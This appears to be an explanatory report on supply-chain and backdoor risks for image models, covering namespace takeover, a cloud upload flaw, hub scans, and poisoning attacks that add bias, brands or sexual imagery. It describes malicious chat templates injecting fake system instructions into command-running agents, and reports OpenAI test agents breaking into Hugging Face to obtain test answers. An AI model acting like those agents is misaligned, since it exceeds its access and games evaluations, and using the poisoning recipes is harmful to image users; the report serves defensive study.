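When another company hosts open weights, the customer can download the published copy and test it, but the results apply to the service only if the host runs the same files. The host may have compressed the weights to save memory or merged an add-on into them.

The host may not know much about the model either. The online generators at Civitai and LibLib both ran the poisoned LoRAs that Chen and colleagues uploaded. A user of those generators would not have had to download the files, but would still have received the attacker's pictures.

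### What a host can do better

The clearest advantage of hosting is security updates. A host that installed Diffusers 0.38.0 on the day of its release protected all its customers from the flaws in earlier versions, while people running Diffusers themselves each had to hear about the problem and update. But hosts can also be slow to update, and customers usually can't see which version a host is running.

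A host can also connect complaints from different customers. A café owner who finds a rival's logo on her poster may dismiss it as chance, but if forty customers report the same logo, the host has good reason to investigate. It can then withdraw the model for everyone the same day, whereas a hub can't withdraw files that people have already downloaded.

Hosts can check pictures before sending them, which would help against some backdoors more than others. A filter for nudity or gore might catch the sexual and bloody images from PoisonLoRA, whatever trigger the attacker chose, but it isn't designed to catch a logo on a coffee cup. Customers who run the model themselves can install the same kind of filter, but they have to maintain it, and anyone with control of the computer can turn it off.

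### What the customer gives up

Customers of a closed service can't test the weights or keep a copy of a version that worked well. The host can replace the model, change its text encoder or start rewriting prompts without changing the product name. OpenAI announced DALL-E's retirement in advance, but that kind of notice doesn't cover changes made while a model is still in service.

Someone with a downloaded file can check for changes by calculating its fingerprint, a short value that a program works out from the file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a different fingerprint. If the café owner records the fingerprint of her watercolour add-on in March and gets the same value in June, she knows that the file hasn't changed. (She doesn't know that it was clean in March.)

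A compromised host can also affect many people quickly. If an attacker replaces the weights on a host's server, every customer gets pictures from the new weights on their next request. If the attacker instead replaces a file on a hub, people who already downloaded the old file can keep using it, unless their software automatically fetches the newest version.

### From Hugging Face to Microsoft's catalogue

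Some cloud companies offer other people's models in a catalogue, and the customer may never see where a model came from. Microsoft Foundry, which was called Azure AI Foundry in 2025, lists many models from Hugging Face alongside those from Microsoft and commercial suppliers.

Suppose a small studio called PaperLantern publishes an image model on Hugging Face as PaperLantern/watercolour, and Foundry's catalogue lists it. A greeting-card company deploys the model from the catalogue. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, sets up an endpoint, which is a rented computer that loads the model, accepts prompts at an address and returns pictures. The card company deals only with Microsoft, so it may assume that Microsoft has made sure the model is really PaperLantern's.

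In 2025 that assumption could be wrong. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) described a weakness in how catalogues and other software identify models. Saraf and Balassiano work at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. After an author deleted an account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model under the same full name. Software that looked up the original model by name alone would then download the new model's files.

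Saraf and Balassiano found several Hugging Face models in Foundry whose authors no longer had accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their computers. When they deployed the model through Foundry, the code ran and gave them the same permissions as the endpoint. An attacker could have used those permissions to gain a foothold in a customer's Azure environment. Hosting would have kept the code off the customer's office computers but still let it into the customer's cloud account.

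When an account is deleted, requests for its models fail until somebody takes the name, which gives users some warning. A takeover is harder to notice if the models were transferred first. If a larger company buys PaperLantern and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the card company's software keeps working and nobody edits the address. If the new owner then deletes the PaperLantern account, an attacker can register the name and upload another model called "watercolour". The attacker's model then takes priority over the redirect, and the card company never sees an error.

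The same weakness affected several services:

| Where Saraf and Balassiano looked | What they found | Change they reported by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Several models with deleted authors; a test takeover gave access to a container with limited scope | Daily scans that block the deployment of orphaned models |
| Azure AI Foundry | Several models with deleted authors; a test takeover gave the endpoint's permissions | None |
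| Kaggle, Google's data science site | Several vulnerable models in the catalogue | None |
| Open-source projects on GitHub | Thousands of projects that refer to reusable names | None |

Google began its scans after receiving the report in February 2025. The scans should stop a customer from deploying a model whose author's account no longer exists, though a daily scan could miss an account name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion. The researchers also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote that the risk still existed when they published.

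The model planted in the Vertex AI test was labelled as a text classifier, but the lookup would work the same way for an image generator. An attacker could also upload backdoored weights in the safetensors format, which a malware scanner would miss because they contain no malicious code.

Pinning a model to one revision defeats this attack, because each revision's identifier depends on its contents. An attacker who takes over PaperLantern's name can't easily create a different model with the old identifier, so a request for the pinned revision should fail. But this works only if the customer's software chooses the revision, and in a catalogue the host may choose it instead.

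Saraf and Balassiano recommend that companies copy important models to their own storage after checking them, and search their code for names that somebody else could register. They found such names in default settings, documentation, example notebooks and the code that loads models.

### A model can change on the way to the cloud

A company can check its weights carefully and still lose control of them when it moves them to rented computers. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), also from Unit 42, describes a flaw in the software that Google's customers use to upload their own models to Vertex AI.

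The software copied the model to a temporary storage area. If the customer hadn't named one, the software generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether that storage area existed, but not who owned it. An attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could create the storage area first and receive the upload. The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service read it. Hadad's automated program reacted in about 0.8 seconds.

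The attack worked only if the customer didn't already have a default storage area in that region. Hadad's example used scikit-learn, a library for simpler models, so the timing could differ for an image checkpoint of several gigabytes. Google completed its fix in version 1.148.0 of the software, released on April 15, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no real attacks.

Hadad's replacement model contained malicious code, but an attacker could have used the same gap to swap in backdoored weights. To catch that swap, a customer would need to compare the fingerprint of the model the cloud service loaded with that of the file on the customer's disk. Checking the file before the upload wouldn't help.

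### What the July 2026 intrusion reached

Many people can depend on one company. Hugging Face, for example, distributes both models and the software that loads them. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its technical timeline, Hugging Face said it believes the agents were trying to get the answers to the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

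Hugging Face's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. The company said there was no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small apps that people host on the site), and that it had verified its published packages and container images (ready-made software bundles) as clean.

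The statement about the packages is stronger than the one about the models. A company can compare a package with a known good copy and show they match. "No evidence of tampering" means only that the investigators had found no signs of it, and their investigation was still under way on July 16.

The technical timeline, published on July 27, showed that the agents had got further into the company's systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), they had gained write access to the company's source code and used it to open a pull request, which proposes a change for others to review. Hugging Face's investigators found no unauthorised changes to the code or to the automated processes that build its software, and the published packages still matched their expected fingerprints. Hugging Face also reported that the intrusion had not affected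 customers' models. The agents had opened five datasets with solutions to security tests.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach treats access, modification and publication as separate claims. The agents had enough access to modify the source code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they did, or that any altered package reached the public. If they had altered a library as widely used as Diffusers, the change could have spread quickly.

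OpenAI published its own technical report in August. OpenAI's agents had been able to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The number helps show the size of the intrusion, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed a public model.

The later accounts made the intrusion look more serious but did not overturn Hugging Face's conclusion about its models and packages, which still depends heavily on the company's own investigation. OpenAI (2026) said on July 29 that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it validate what the agents had done in both companies' networks. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also took part, but to assess the agents' behaviour. Neither task is an independent check of the millions of models on the hub.

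The agents were apparently looking for test answers, which is also somewhat reassuring, because changing an image model wouldn't have helped them. An attacker who wanted to spread a backdoor might have used the same access to tamper with one. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Stolen tokens put models at risk as well as private data, because somebody with a token that allows uploads could publish a new version of a model under its real owner's name.

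### What an API customer can test

A customer without access to the weights can still send prompts and study the pictures. The simplest check is to run the same set of prompts every week. Some services let customers choose a seed, a number that determines the starting noise. With the same weights, prompt, seed and settings, a diffusion model should produce the same picture each time, apart from small differences caused by hardware or software.

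If the service runs a model with open weights, the customer can download them, generate images locally from the same prompts and compare the results. A large difference suggests that the host has changed something, though it could be the weights, the sampler or the wording of the prompt. A closed model has no public copy to compare with. If the same prompt for a bicycle gives a different-looking image this week than last week, the customer can't tell which one the advertised model would have produced.

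A host might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it does this for a share q of requests, the chance that a customer's n test prompts include at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the host sends a random 10% of requests to the cheaper model, a test of 30 prompts has about a 96% chance of reaching that model at least once. A dishonest host that recognised the weekly test could send those prompts to the right model and everything else to the cheaper one, so it would help to vary the prompts.

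FID is less useful for this purpose because a backdoored copy can score about as well as the clean model it replaces. Comparing individual pictures generated from the same seed would be a more sensitive test, because even a small change to the weights can move details around.

Researchers have studied undisclosed model substitution mostly in language models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin; preprint 2024, conference paper 2025) compared text from 31 commercial endpoints with text from Meta's released Llama weights. Text from 11 of the endpoints differed by more than chance would explain. Compressed weights or different software settings can also change the text, so the differences don't show that the hosts were cheating.

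*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text had trouble detecting subtle substitutions, such as a compressed copy of the same model or a different model that answered only some requests. Tests worked better when the host also revealed the probability the model gave each word, which many hosts don't do.

Neither study covers image models. Their basic method of comparing many outputs from a service with many from a trusted copy should also work for images, but their error rates don't apply to them. Image generators also don't give each word a probability.

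The closest equivalent may be the noise that the denoiser predicts at each step. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) imagine a host that has unknowingly downloaded a backdoored model, trained it further on private data and put it into service. The host won't show its weights to an outside auditor, but agrees by contract to hand over its noise predictions and 500 clean samples, which the auditor uses to look for signs of a backdoor. An ordinary API customer gets neither, although Guan and colleagues designed their detector to work with only requests and the resulting pictures.

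A test for substitution also doesn't show whether the advertised model has a backdoor. If the café owner switches to a hosted version of her watercolour model, she might show that its pictures match those from the published weights. But if the backdoor is in the published weights, the prompt "iced lavender latte" will put the rival's logo on the cup in both versions.

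## Have backdoored image models been found in circulation?

Researchers have built many backdoored image models and uploaded a few to real sites as tests. Whether anyone has released one to harm the public is unknown. Large scans of model hubs found malicious releases in 2026, but these contained malware or rigged configuration files. None of the scans generated pictures and checked them for hidden behaviour.

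To show that backdoored image models are in circulation, somebody would have to find one that a person outside the research had released for public use. Laboratory attacks show only that a backdoor works, and platform tests show only that a site might not stop it. In one such test, Civitai and LibLib accepted PoisonLoRA's private uploads.

### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

On November 26, 2026, a security researcher who uses the name Root0ne scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in a project called Malspark and reported five as malicious. All five were language models in GGUF, a format that people mostly use to run language models on their own computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF models.

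Malspark checked GGUF model files for extra data after the end of the weights, where programs that run these models never read. It also checked for tampering with the chat template, a small script that arranges a conversation into the text a language model receives. ThreatRoundup reports that Malspark examined 572,184 of these templates without running them.

Two of the malicious models came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows trojan hidden after the weights. The trojan was inactive until the user ran a command to unpack it, so a November 26 update from the account changed the templates to make the models begin every reply with that command. Three models from another account, timdedid, targeted AI agents with permission to run commands. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

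The timdedid template resembles a backdoor because an ordinary phrase activates behaviour the user doesn't know about. But the condition is in a script that anyone can read, whereas a backdoor in the weights leaves no such text. Malspark released a tool that can make a clean copy of an infected GGUF file. As *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out, the copy keeps the original weights, so it would also keep any backdoor in them.

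Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000, but this rate makes the hub look safer than the scan can show, because the total includes repositories that neither check applies to. For example, a Stable Diffusion LoRA saved as safetensors normally has no chat template and isn't a GGUF file. Among the GGUF repositories alone, the rate is about one in 45,000.

The download counts also don't show how many people were affected. The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27, and the title of Malspark's report calls these "victims". Faisal notes that one person can download a model several times, so the number of people affected could be lower. Loading the models did nothing harmful by itself. A Mir2k user had to paste the command into Windows, and a timdedid user had to have an agent that could run it. The count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled all five repositories.

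Other audits of chat templates give different rates. *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700. It counts templates that secretly change what a model writes even if they run no code, which may explain some of the difference. An older analysis on Ecosyste.ms covered more than 116,000 GGUF models and found one dangerous template, a security researcher's own demonstration.

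A scan also goes out of date quickly. On November 29 and 30, days after Malspark's scan, attackers flooded Hugging Face and GitHub with pages advertising fake cheats for the game Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog linked the campaign to at least 201 model repositories and 3,501 Spaces. Some of the model repositories were empty. The Spaces sent visitors to GitHub and then to an outside website for the malware, so a scan for malicious model files could have missed the campaign even if run a week later.

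### Running models to see what they do

Malspark inspected files without running them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) instead loaded and ran 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle.

Their system, ModelShield, runs each model in an isolated process with a made-up input, such as random pixels for a vision model. It records the model's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another computer. It then compares these calls with 195 patterns of harmful activity. ModelShield has to separate the model's calls from those of other software, which can make thousands of ordinary calls while a model loads.

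ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models it ran from that hub. Ali and Case describe two of them as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and the other collected information about the computer and sent it out. Four existing scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for its own checks, detected 56%. These percentages leave out any malicious models that ModelShield missed, so all four scanners might detect a smaller share of the full set.

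ModelShield's rate is about 250 times Malspark's, but the two projects looked for different attacks in different types of files. ModelShield also tested only recent uploads, some of which Hugging Face may have removed before Malspark's scan. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that Hugging Face became safer between May and November.

The second real-world sample seems to be a repository called test-lora-weights, which *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes separately. One of its files had a name that Diffusers uses for saved LoRAs, so it may have targeted people who make images. Loading the files ran commands, read sensitive data and contacted outside servers. The package looks like an image add-on but contains malicious code, and the report does not describe a hidden effect on images.

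ModelShield wouldn't detect a backdoor that only changed the pictures a model generates. An image generator makes the same kinds of system calls whether it draws a plain coffee cup or one with a rival's logo, because it does the same calculations with different numbers and then saves a picture. The random test input would also be very unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger.

### What the scanning partners count

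Hugging Face also shows results from outside security companies, including Protect AI and JFrog. In May 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. This total is probably old, because *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports four million scans, covering 1.4 million repositories, for April 2025.

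If the numbers cover the same set of repositories, Protect AI had found issues in about 3.7% of them. That is nearly a hundred times ModelShield's rate on Hugging Face, largely because an "issue" is a much broader category than a working attack. A pickle file can be unsafe even if it contains no malicious code.

Nguyen and colleagues also searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged in its database as of January 2026. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%), which appeared in more than 21,000 places across over 5,000 repositories. They also found 419 fine-tuned descendants of flagged models and more than 1,200 apps on Hugging Face that used flagged models.

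A model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, and many of those who did may have come to no harm. But Nguyen and colleagues found no sign, in the recurring code patterns they analysed, that developers had verified where a model came from. A public warning evidently doesn't stop people from building on a model. A backdoored image model might spread even more easily, since it would probably have no warning.

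Nguyen and colleagues define Protect AI's "backdoor" category as hidden changes to a model's architecture (its arrangement of layers and operations) that manipulate its output for certain inputs. EvilEdit and PoisonLoRA change the numbers inside ordinary layers, so a search for suspicious architecture would find nothing unusual. The category's name therefore doesn't mean that the company checks for hidden image triggers.

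| Count | What the researchers examined | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malspark, reported by ThreatRoundup | Chat templates and extra data in GGUF files | 3,273,389 repositories, including 226,310 with GGUF models | 5 malicious models |
| Ali and Case | System calls while models loaded and ran | 145,000 models | 41 malicious models |
| Protect AI, reported by The Next Web | Unsafe or suspicious features in model files | Probably 1.4 million repositories | 51,700 models with issues |
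| Nguyen and colleagues | Mentions of flagged models in public code | 16,977 flagged models | 3,757 used by name in at least one project |

### Are they rare, or has nobody looked?

These counts include no confirmed backdoored image models. Such models may be rare, or people may not have searched for them with suitable tools.

Backdoored image models are probably rare. The attackers behind the malicious releases of 2026 mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or the use of somebody's computer, which they can turn into money. It's harder to profit from a backdoor that adds a logo to other people's images. A backdoor would also attract complaints if its trigger were common, and might never affect anyone if its trigger were unusual.

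The low cost of an attack weakens this argument, because even a small payoff might justify one. If an attacker sold the password to an add-on like PoisonLoRA's, the buyers would also have no reason to report it.

The lack of suitable searches for backdoored image models is better documented. Chen and colleagues found no tools for detecting backdoors at Civitai or LibLib, and Malspark's scan covered neither site. User complaints are a poor substitute for such searches, because people expect image generators to make strange mistakes.

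A little arithmetic shows how much a search would have to cover. Suppose a share r of models have backdoors, and a test catches a share d of those. If researchers test n models chosen at random, the chance that they find nothing is:

chance of finding nothing = (1 − r · d)ⁿ

For the scans above, d is close to 0 for a backdoor that changes only the images a model generates. The scans would therefore almost certainly find none, whether such backdoors are common or nonexistent, even across the millions of repositories in Malspark's scan.

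Suppose researchers had a test that caught half of all image backdoors. If they tested 3,000 randomly chosen image models from a hub and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.2% of the hub's image models had backdoors, because at a rate of 0.2% there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none. But on a hub with 90,000 image generators, 0.2% is still 180 models.

Both explanations could be true. For now, the claim that image backdoors are rare depends mostly on guesses about what attackers want, and the hub-wide counts provide almost no evidence for it.

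### What would prove a case

Suppose the café owner reports that her watercolour add-on puts a rival's logo on every iced lavender latte it draws. To confirm an attack, other people would need the file, a trigger that also works for them, a comparison with a clean model, and evidence that somebody did it on purpose.

Investigators need the exact version of the file the user ran, its fingerprint, and a record of who published it and when. People who downloaded the Mir2k models before November 26 got the hidden trojan but not the template that prompted users to start it, so two investigators with different versions could reach different conclusions. For a LoRA, investigators also need the base model, the sampler, and the strength it was applied at, since a backdoor like PoisonLoRA's phishing address can disappear at low strength.

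A single picture with a logo proves very little. Investigators should generate a large batch of images with the suspected trigger and another with similar prompts that omit it, using the same seeds. If the logo appears in 95 of 100 lavender lattes and 2 of 100 vanilla lattes, chance is not a reasonable explanation, but it could easily produce a difference between 20 and 14. Someone else should then get similar results from the same file.

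Investigators would also have to run the same prompts on the base model without the add-on. Otherwise they might attribute to a LoRA something the base model already does, such as DreamShaper's occasional Nike logos. Comparing the suspect LoRA with a clean one in a similar style would also help, since any add-on can change how often certain objects appear. If the suspect file is a merged checkpoint, investigators need the models that went into it, and the uploader may not have listed them all. A model trained from scratch may have no clean counterpart.

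Intent is the hardest part of a suspected backdoor to establish. An add-on trained on photographs from one coffee chain could learn to draw that chain's logo without its maker intending it. An invisible character used as the trigger, or a working phishing address in the picture, would be much harder to explain as an accident. Messages, payments or training captions that pair the trigger with the logo would be stronger evidence of intent. So would the same hidden behaviour in several unrelated add-ons from one account.

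Even a deliberate backdoor might not be meant to harm the public. In 2024, JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran hidden code, but most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users (l33tdawg, 2024, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*). *Some Models Pose Security Risk* traces many flagged models to a South Korean research network, which also suggests they were made for security research. A team studying image backdoors could likewise upload a test model and forget to label it.

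The person who uploaded a backdoored file may not have made the backdoor. A hobbyist who merges three LoRAs can unknowingly pass on a backdoor from one of them, so investigators would have to trace the behaviour to the earliest file that shows it before accusing anyone.

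## What harm could a backdoored image model do to the public and to the company using it?

A backdoored image model could give people biased, hateful or sexual images they didn't ask for. It could also put a rival's brand or copied artwork into the products of a company that uses the model, or make the company look racist. Researchers have built models that produce several of these kinds of images, but their experiments measured the images, not their effect on viewers.

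Some papers use the term "threats to social security" for the public harms, meaning threats to the safety of society, which propaganda, illegal images or a loss of trust could damage. The harms below don't involve malicious code in a model package, which does other kinds of damage, such as stealing passwords.

### Slanted pictures that match the prompt

A user who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see that something went wrong. A biased picture is harder to notice because it contains everything the user asked for, and the attacker controls only details the prompt didn't specify. For example, a user who asks for a president writing a letter gets that picture, but the president is usually bald and wearing a red tie.

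That example comes from *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), a USENIX Security paper. Their 2024 preprint, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, describes the experiments in detail. The trigger is a pair of ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing", and the bias is meant to appear only when a prompt contains both.

The attacker has to get pictures into the training data but doesn't need to control the training. The attacker could be an employee, the company that runs the service, someone who publishes a fine-tuned model, or a stranger who posts pictures online and waits for a developer to collect them.

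Suitable pictures are hard to find. In LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, 1,005 captions contained both "president" and "writing", but only one of those pictures showed a bald president in a red tie. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to write prompts and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to generate the pictures. They removed mentions of the bald head and red tie from the captions so the model would learn to associate these details with the two trigger words.

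The shortened captions are still true, which helps the pictures get into a training set. Developers often discard web images whose captions don't match them, and this would catch many attacks that rely on false captions. About 78% of the image-caption pairs in this attack passed a standard check for mismatched captions.

The researchers used 400 poisoned pictures to create each backdoor. They added 400 clean pictures for each of the two trigger words to teach the model to behave normally when a prompt contained only one of them. To test each backdoor, they had GPT-4 write 300 varied prompts containing both words and generated 20 pictures from each prompt, or 6,000 in total. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, judged the pictures. It agreed with human judges on 97.6% of a sample for the doctor backdoor and 90.4% for the top hat backdoor.

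| Trigger words | Detail the attacker wants | Model | Clean model | Backdoored model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "president" + "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 |
| "Chinese" + "eating" | Old person | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 |
| "professor" + "cinematic" | Woman | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 |
| "president" + "writing" | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 |
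| "doctor" + "reading" | Dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 |
| "Einstein" + "writing" | Top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 |

The preprint's abstract says the biases increase by four to eight times, but this is true of only four of the six backdoors. The clean model already drew an old person in 43.9% of pictures of Chinese people eating, so the attack had less room to increase that bias.

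Success rates were higher when the researchers used one short prompt 1,000 times. "A photo of a doctor reading a book" gave a dark-skinned doctor every time, and the average success rate across the backdoors was about 94%. The lower figures in the table better reflect real use, because people write prompts in many different ways.

The attack is also cheap. In their preprint, Naseh and colleagues estimate that one set of poisoned pictures costs $12.80 to $17.80, while the conference abstract gives $10 to $15. The preprint's estimate covers GPT-4 and Midjourney fees but not the computer time for fine-tuning. An attacker who plants pictures in somebody else's training data wouldn't have to pay for the computer time.

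Adding more clean data didn't remove the bias. When 400 of 200,000 training pictures (0.2%) were poisoned, the bias rate was still well above the clean model's. The researchers also trained two backdoored models further on 5,000 to 50,000 clean pictures. The bias weakened as they added clean data, but it remained higher than in a clean model. This is some of the limited evidence on whether a backdoor survives when somebody else fine-tunes the model.

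Other researchers have since reused the method. *AutoDebias* (2025) describes 17 models poisoned to test a way of removing bias, some of which show people in Nike T-shirts. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, 2025) presents a subtler attack, which plugs a small module into an existing model without retraining it. The module shifts the numbers that represent the prompt in a chosen direction and adjusts the shift to suit each prompt. The changes vary from picture to picture, so an investigator can't look for one repeated detail, such as a red tie.

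### Would anyone notice, and would it change their minds?

To judge how well the bias stayed hidden, Naseh and colleagues measured how closely the pictures matched their prompts. The scores hardly changed (20.1 for the backdoored doctor model and 20.2 for the clean one). The researchers also argued that users would be less suspicious if the bias appeared in well under 100% of pictures.

Neither of these shows what people notice. The human judges in the study knew what to look for because they were checking LLaVA's answers. A better test would give people ordinary sets of pictures and ask whether anything seemed odd. The results would probably depend on the detail, since a yellow wall is much easier to overlook than Einstein in a top hat.

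The bias also appeared when a prompt contained only one word of the trigger pair. After the attack on "professor" and "cinematic", the word "professor" alone produced a woman in 59.7% of pictures, compared with 14.7% from the clean model. For "doctor" alone, the rate of dark-skinned doctors rose from 16.6% to 33.9%. Someone testing single words might therefore find part of the bias without guessing the pair.

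Leaks like these also affect how many slanted pictures a backdoor produces. The researchers chose common words so that ordinary users would type them, but they couldn't collect enough real prompts containing both words of a pair. They had searched two large collections, one of which, DiffusionDB, covers 14 million generated images. This is why GPT-4 had to write the test prompts. A rough estimate of the backdoor's reach is:

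extra slanted pictures = pictures made × share of prompts with the trigger × (backdoored rate − clean rate)

Suppose people use the professor model to make 10 million pictures, and one prompt in 100,000 contains both trigger words. The backdoor would change about 60 of those 100 pictures. If one prompt in 5,000 contains "professor" without "cinematic", the leak would change about 900 of those 2,000 pictures. The shares are invented, but the example shows that a badly contained backdoor could affect more people than one that works exactly as intended, though it would also be easier to find.

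Naseh and colleagues didn't test whether the pictures change people's opinions, leaving that to future work. They cite earlier studies in which writing assistants with built-in opinions influenced their users' views. Those users were writing about the subject themselves, so the effect may be different for someone who glances at an illustration. An experiment could show one group pictures from a clean model and another group pictures from a backdoored one, then ask both the same questions about topics such as doctors or presidents.

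In some of these examples, it is unclear whether the backdoor would do harm or good. The preprint describes generating dark-skinned doctors as a way to reinforce harmful stereotypes, but more pictures of dark-skinned doctors might weaken them. The researchers acknowledge that the same method could correct biases by making pictures of important professions more representative.

### Propaganda

A bald man in a red tie is a weak political message, because most viewers wouldn't connect him with a party or a candidate. An attacker could choose somebody recognisable instead. Huang and colleagues used a few photographs to teach a model a false meaning for "young people", so that the phrase produced Donald Trump's face. But anyone who asks for young people standing on the moon and gets Trump will know something is wrong with the model.

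The clearer the propaganda message in a backdoored model's images, the sooner users will complain or switch to another model. A subtle message lasts longer, but its effect on each viewer is probably small, so it would need many viewers to matter.

The company that runs a popular generator could reach the most people, and Naseh and colleagues include such a company among their possible attackers. However, it wouldn't need to backdoor the weights, because it could secretly add words to its customers' prompts. Customers would get the same slanted pictures, and anyone who tested the published weights would find nothing.

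### Hateful and sexual pictures from innocent prompts

Some attacks aim to shock the user. The MasqLoRA add-ons, for example, produced disturbing images when somebody typed "high-quality". In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of harm from poisoned training data. They found that poisoning works but spreads to prompts the attacker didn't target, partly because a model treats similar concepts alike. A model poisoned to draw something hateful for "cat" might also do it for "kitten" or "tiger", which would make the attack easier to discover. The researchers then designed a version of the attack that spreads less.

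Huang and colleagues imagine an artist who downloads a backdoored model and teaches it to draw their dog. The attacker has linked the phrase "beautiful lawn" to pictures of a naked person. When the artist asks for the dog standing on a beautiful lawn, the model draws the dog standing on a naked person.

The artist would normally see this picture first and delete it. The danger is greater with a product that shows pictures nobody has checked, such as an app that illustrates bedtime stories as a parent reads them aloud. A nudity filter would probably block the worst pictures, but it might miss a hateful symbol on a character's T-shirt.

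Ordinary users wouldn't know the secret string that triggers PoisonLoRA's password-style backdoors. The backdoors would instead harm people who appear in the sexual or bloody images or are later shown them.

### Brands in the picture

*BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical fast-food corporation, X-Co, that offers a technology company, Y-Tech, more advertising revenue for including X-Co's brand in its image generator. When a user types "burger", X-Co's branding is likely to appear in the picture. Y-Tech blends the branding in naturally to avoid a backlash. Here the model's supplier works with the attacker to target its own users.

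The researchers linked "burger" to McDonald's, "coffee" to Starbucks and "drink" to Coca-Cola. They collected 1,376 branded stock photographs and used 250 for each brand. They targeted the image generators Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, all of which are now old.

The attacks changed three parts of each generator. The simplest attack changes the program that splits a prompt into tokens, so that it adds or substitutes the brand's name when the prompt contains the trigger. This doesn't change the weights. Somebody who read the code could easily find the attack, but a customer of a hosted service never sees the code. The other two attacks retrain the text encoder or the denoiser on the branded photographs.

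In earlier attacks, the target often had nothing to do with the prompt, so researchers could count a success whenever the right object disappeared. A Starbucks backdoor has to keep the coffee and add the logo. Vice and colleagues therefore proposed several measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Classification success rate | How often an image classifier recognises the attacker's brand |
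| Captioning success rate | How often the attack shows up in a computer-written description of the picture |
| Robustness | Whether the classifier recognises either the brand or the product the user asked for |
| Confidence | How sure the classifier is of its answer |
| Change in utility | How far results on ordinary prompts differ from those of the original model |

Vice and colleagues report that their backdoors increased the bias towards the brands to more than five times its usual level, without making the generators less useful. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If a clean model draws a Starbucks logo on 2% of its coffee cups, a fivefold increase brings that to 10%, which a user might never notice, but a starting rate of 15% would rise to 75%.

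The study describes the attacks as a way to manipulate users' feelings about a product, but it measures only the pictures and the model. Another experiment would have to test whether people who see more Starbucks cups think better of Starbucks or buy more coffee.

The same triggers appear in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), which also describes "extreme" models that favour a brand even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* also adds logos without a trigger, so a model like that could affect every user.

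The damage to a business could be ordinary. The café owner with a rival's logo on her posters would have to reprint them, and the rival might complain that she was using its trademark. A packaging company could face the same problem with thousands of printed boxes. In both cases, somebody would have looked at the picture before printing, so the logo would go unnoticed only if it were small or looked as if it belonged there.

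### A promotion that makes a company look racist

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker could use a backdoor to damage a company's reputation. The attacker first publishes an image model in which the word "miner" produces a Black miner. A company that makes shovels downloads the model and trains it to depict its product. The company then releases the customised model to the public and invites people to create advertising ideas.

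A participant types "The miners like [V] shovel", where "[V] shovel" is the name the model has learned for the product. The picture shows a Black miner. Other participants get the same result every time, and it begins to look as if the company associates hard manual labour with one race. The attacker then reports the company for discrimination.

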